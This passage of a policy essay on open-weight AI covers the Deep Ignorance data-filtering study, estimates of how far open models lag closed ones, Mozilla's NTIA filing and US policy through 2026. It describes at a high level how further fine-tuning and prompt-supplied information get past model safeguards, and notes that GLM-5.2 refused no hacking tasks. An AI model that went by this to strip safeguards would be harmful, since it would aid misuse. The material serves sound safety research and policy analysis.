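If nobody can recall a model, its developer has to make it safe before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learns dangerous material is harder to misuse. The team, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first removed documents on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, and filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

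The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but far worse on the removed subjects. It was also hard to teach them those subjects through further training. Such training had broken earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, often fewer, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word).

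O'Brien and colleagues didn't think this was much for a determined attacker, who could train for longer. They thought good data might be the main obstacle, since the fairly harmless collection they used had cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and none of their defences withstood an attacker who both did this and trained the model further. It's also unclear how well the result applies to much larger models, which can work more out for themselves. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect, so a partial reduction may achieve very little.

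The study also supports Mozilla's claim that safety research needs open weights. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3, an open model, to build their list of suspicious terms, and they published their own models so that others could attack them. Outsiders can't run this kind of experiment through a chat window. But researchers can do many such experiments on small or deliberately limited models, so nobody has to publish the most capable ones.

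### How long a closed model stays ahead

If open models eventually catch up, keeping a capable model closed only delays the danger. Withers expected the delay to grow, because training was becoming more expensive and the leading companies more secretive. By 2026 it was fairly short:

| Who measured it | What they compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
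| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months on average |

The institute's estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gives a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. One of its tests has 70 tasks, ranging from some for people without technical training to others for experts. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February on these tasks. Epoch AI based its general estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the methods differ, the table can't show whether the gap narrowed during 2026, but none of its estimates exceeds seven months.

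The safeguards on open models haven't kept pace with their capabilities. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals would have helped against casual misuse, though a determined attacker could have removed them.

A closed model's safeguards therefore give society a few months to prepare. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI suggested using such a delay to give the operators of power grids and other essential services early access to capable models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and get better at detecting outbreaks. Six months may be enough to find and fix many of the software flaws a new model can exploit, but it's very little time to prepare for a new pathogen. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest in biology, even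 though the evidence of actual harm is much weaker there than for sexual images.

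## Whether open models spread economic power, and what the government decided

Mozilla told NTIA that open models, alongside other measures, make the AI market more competitive. If that is right, a government that restricts open weights to reduce misuse also protects the leading AI companies from competition.

### What free weights change for a newcomer

An AI model is expensive to create but cheap to copy, and NTIA compared it with a book or a television show. A few suppliers tend to dominate markets like this, because a successful company can spend more on its next product and drive out rivals. A newcomer that trains its own model has to pay the whole cost before it sells anything.

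Now suppose the newcomer wants to sell a tool that searches legal documents. If a good model's weights are public, the newcomer can skip most of the training, fine-tune the model on legal texts and compete on the quality of the tool. It doesn't have to send its clients' documents to another company. It also depends less on one supplier. As NTIA pointed out, the maker of a closed model can cut off a start-up that threatens to become a competitor.

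How much the newcomer saves depends on its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed supplier charges $2 per 1,000 queries, while a rented server that runs an open model costs $6,000 a month and can answer 10 million queries. The closed model would cost $1,000 for 500,000 queries a month and $18,000 for 9 million, while the server would cost $6,000 either way. A small company can instead pay a hosting company to run the open model. Many hosts can offer the same weights, so they have to compete on price, and for most start-ups that competition is probably worth more than being able to run the model themselves.

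### Where power stays concentrated

NTIA thought open weights could make the market for products built on AI more competitive, but would probably have little effect on the companies that train the most advanced models. Those companies need enormous computing power. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $7 billion at a conservative price estimate, while leading universities had hundreds. A task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to share computing power and data with researchers across the country.

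Closed developers also have an advantage in data, because they can learn from their users' conversations, which the developer of an open model usually doesn't see. Open models also need someone to run them, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups told NTIA that nothing obliges the big cloud companies to host open models and that these companies may favour their own. When they do host open models, they profit from the computing. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, agreed in 2023 to offer Meta's Llama 2 as well, and said that more choice would help it remain the leading cloud platform for AI.

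Large firms also have their own reasons to give models away. NTIA listed several: the model may become the standard everyone builds on, outsiders improve it for free, and the firm may be able to sell licences later. The ACLU and its partners warned that a firm might abandon openness once it had gained enough from it, knowing that smaller developers couldn't afford to carry on alone. Customers would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but with better models coming out every few months, an old one may not stay competitive for long.

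NTIA concluded that public weights alone may not bring large and lasting benefits, and might even make the market look more competitive than it is. Mozilla had conceded much the same in its filing. Mozilla's argument holds up fairly well for companies that build products on models, but it is weak for companies that want to train leading models themselves.

### What NTIA recommended

In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them, or leave them alone or actively promote them. It chose monitoring, finding that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It also thought a ban would make the missing evidence harder to collect, because researchers would have fewer models to study.

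The government was to work in three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** Agencies would support research, encourage audits (and require them where appropriate), and keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. They would examine the best closed models closely, because these indicate what open models will soon be able to do.
2. **Evaluate it.** Agencies would compare each risk with a threshold set in advance. They would also measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.
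3. **Act if necessary.** The government could restrict access to some models, or intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

In an appendix, NTIA illustrated the thresholds with an example about weapons. Officials would ask how much education someone needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If a person with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would not need to act. The agency offered this only as a template, but it was more specific than Mozilla's comment about how much marginal risk would be too much.

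The plan depended on acting quickly, because a restriction works best before any open model has the dangerous ability. One commenter told NTIA that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones, and another put the gap at six months to a year. By 2026, estimates of the gap were seven months or less. The agency admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

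### How closely the report matched Mozilla's requests

| What Mozilla wanted | What NTIA did |
|---|---|
| Judge open models by marginal risk | Adopted the test, and added a comparison with open models already in circulation |
| Look beyond weights to the whole AI stack | Described openness as a spectrum, but left regulation across the stack outside its scope |
| Take unknown benefits into account | Quoted Mozilla on them, but also wanted agencies to track unlikely risks |
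| Avoid export controls | Recommended no restrictions for now, but kept export controls as an option |
| Consider free-speech protection for sharing weights | Reported the argument and an opposing one, and left the question to the courts |
| Fund research and support open development | Recommended funding research, and suggested subsidies for open models |

Mozilla got most of what it wanted, but it's hard to say how much its filing contributed. NTIA cited the filing in six endnotes. The agency would very likely have adopted the marginal-risk test anyway, since Mozilla is one of 17 commenters cited in the note on it. The filing more plausibly influenced what NTIA wrote about switching costs, where Mozilla is the only commenter quoted, but that was a supporting detail and the main recommendation didn't depend on it.

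Mozilla welcomed NTIA's report the week it came out. It was pleased that NTIA had recommended no immediate restrictions, centred its analysis on marginal risk and treated openness as a spectrum. It also quoted, without objecting, the finding that restrictions might become appropriate in future. Mozilla said NTIA had "heard these concerns" about rash decisions. That reasonably describes the outcome but doesn't show that Mozilla's filing caused it.

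### US policy since the report

Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. NTIA had written its report as advice to the president under that order, so the new administration did not have to follow it.

In March 2025 Mozilla responded to a White House request for AI policy ideas. It repeated its opposition to export controls and its support for NAIRR, and it wanted public bodies to use open source models, partly to save money. As evidence it cited a McKinsey survey in which 60% of decision-makers reported lower implementation costs with open source AI than with proprietary tools. Mozilla had collaborated on the survey, and implementation is only part of the cost of using a model.

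The White House published its AI Action Plan that July and took a more favourable view of open models than NTIA had. The administration wanted the US to have leading open models "founded on American values", and argued that such models could become global standards. It left developers to decide whether to release a model. It also planned to improve access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and to have NTIA help small businesses adopt open models. Mozilla and many others had asked for much of this.

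In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of AI. It lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Under guidelines that followed in August, developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing, while American open-weight models would be exempt, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Testing is voluntary, but industry executives thought it would be risky to refuse. Xinhua added that exempt models might still face review if their abilities increased sharply.

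Testing the best closed models fits NTIA's advice to treat them as an early warning. The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release is most valuable for models that can't be recalled. It may matter little while American open models are well behind American closed ones, but it would matter a great deal if they caught up. The exact rules were also hard to establish, because the administration still hadn't published the framework in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions.

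### Chinese models in American products

Meanwhile, American companies were adopting open models from China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated this for seven months, and their Republican chairmen published a critical report in November 2026. They found that companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. American developers offered no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

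IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two of the companies use the models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything.

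This is quite good evidence for the mechanism Mozilla described. The companies avoided the cost of training, adapted the models to their own needs and didn't have to send customers' data to the developer. But they are hardly the small newcomers that defenders of openness usually have in mind. The investigators requested documents from only three companies; the third was Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies' experience shows how Chinese models can be useful, but not how widely they are used. The chairmen said that much of this use is hard to track.

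DoorDash also estimated that replacing one Chinese model within a larger system could take six months. NTIA's earlier claim that open models let companies switch between models "seamlessly" and without added costs now looks too optimistic. Open weights make it easy to change the company that hosts a model, but changing the model itself can still take a lot of engineering and testing.

The terms can change as well. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This resembles the ACLU's warning about firms that withdraw openness once others rely on it. The chairmen also say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses while receiving state funds and subsidised computing power. If so, today's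 low prices may not last, although anyone who already has the weights can keep running them.

The chairmen were also worried about security, citing public reports that in the autumn of 2026 an attacker had breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions using an open source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That would be a more serious case than any NTIA had to consider, but the marginal risk depends on whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model.

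Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The ban would limit who may use the models, whereas NTIA had mainly considered limits on publishing weights. For models from abroad, the US can enforce limits on use much more easily than limits on publication. Less than two weeks later, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, pointing to lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

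### Whether openness supports American leadership

Mozilla told the White House in 2025 that if the US promoted open source AI, more products around the world would be built on American technology. Companies in a rival country adopted the Chinese models without a sales agreement, which suggests that this strategy can work. But it works for any country that publishes models people want, so openness by itself gives the US no advantage. The strongest American developers have mostly kept their best models closed.

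Open American models also seem to have helped Chinese developers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA in 2024 that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama for their own models. But keeping weights private didn't fully protect the American lead. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of closed American models and reproduce their abilities.

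Restricting American weights therefore probably wouldn't have kept the US ahead, and it would have left American companies with even fewer domestic alternatives. The US never imposed such a restriction, so regulation doesn't explain the shortage of competitive American open models. This makes Mozilla's case for public investment stronger than its case for leaving developers alone. The two chairmen, who are much more hostile to Chinese open models than Mozilla is, also want the US to invest in its own open models.

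*Owners, not renters*, Mozilla's strategy for 2026, gave a practical reason why closed systems were winning. A developer can build a prototype in minutes with a closed provider, which supplies the model, computing power, safeguards and billing together. A developer who prefers open AI has to assemble these from dozens of separate projects that often don't work together. Mozilla.ai is building software to connect them. Mozilla also called computing power "the choke point", because access to specialised chips still determines who can train and run models on a large scale.

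Mozilla expects openness to win when it becomes "the better deal", and Airbnb and DoorDash appear to have chosen it for that reason. Both companies also have engineers who can assemble the components. But companies that choose on price and performance will take the best open model available, whichever country it comes from.

By June 2026 Surman no longer based his argument on American leadership and instead proposed that a coalition of middle powers build open AI outside both Silicon Valley and China's laboratories. He proposed this partly because the US government had recently suspended access to Mythos, a closed Anthropic model. The suspension alarmed governments and companies abroad. No government could cut off access to an open model in the same way once people had copies of it.

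Surman also cited a study by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Open models' share of the text processed through the service rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but the increase is large. Surman's coalition would still need to train models good enough to compete with China's. He mentioned public support for open source in Canada, the EU and the UK, but didn't estimate what training those models would cost or say who would pay.
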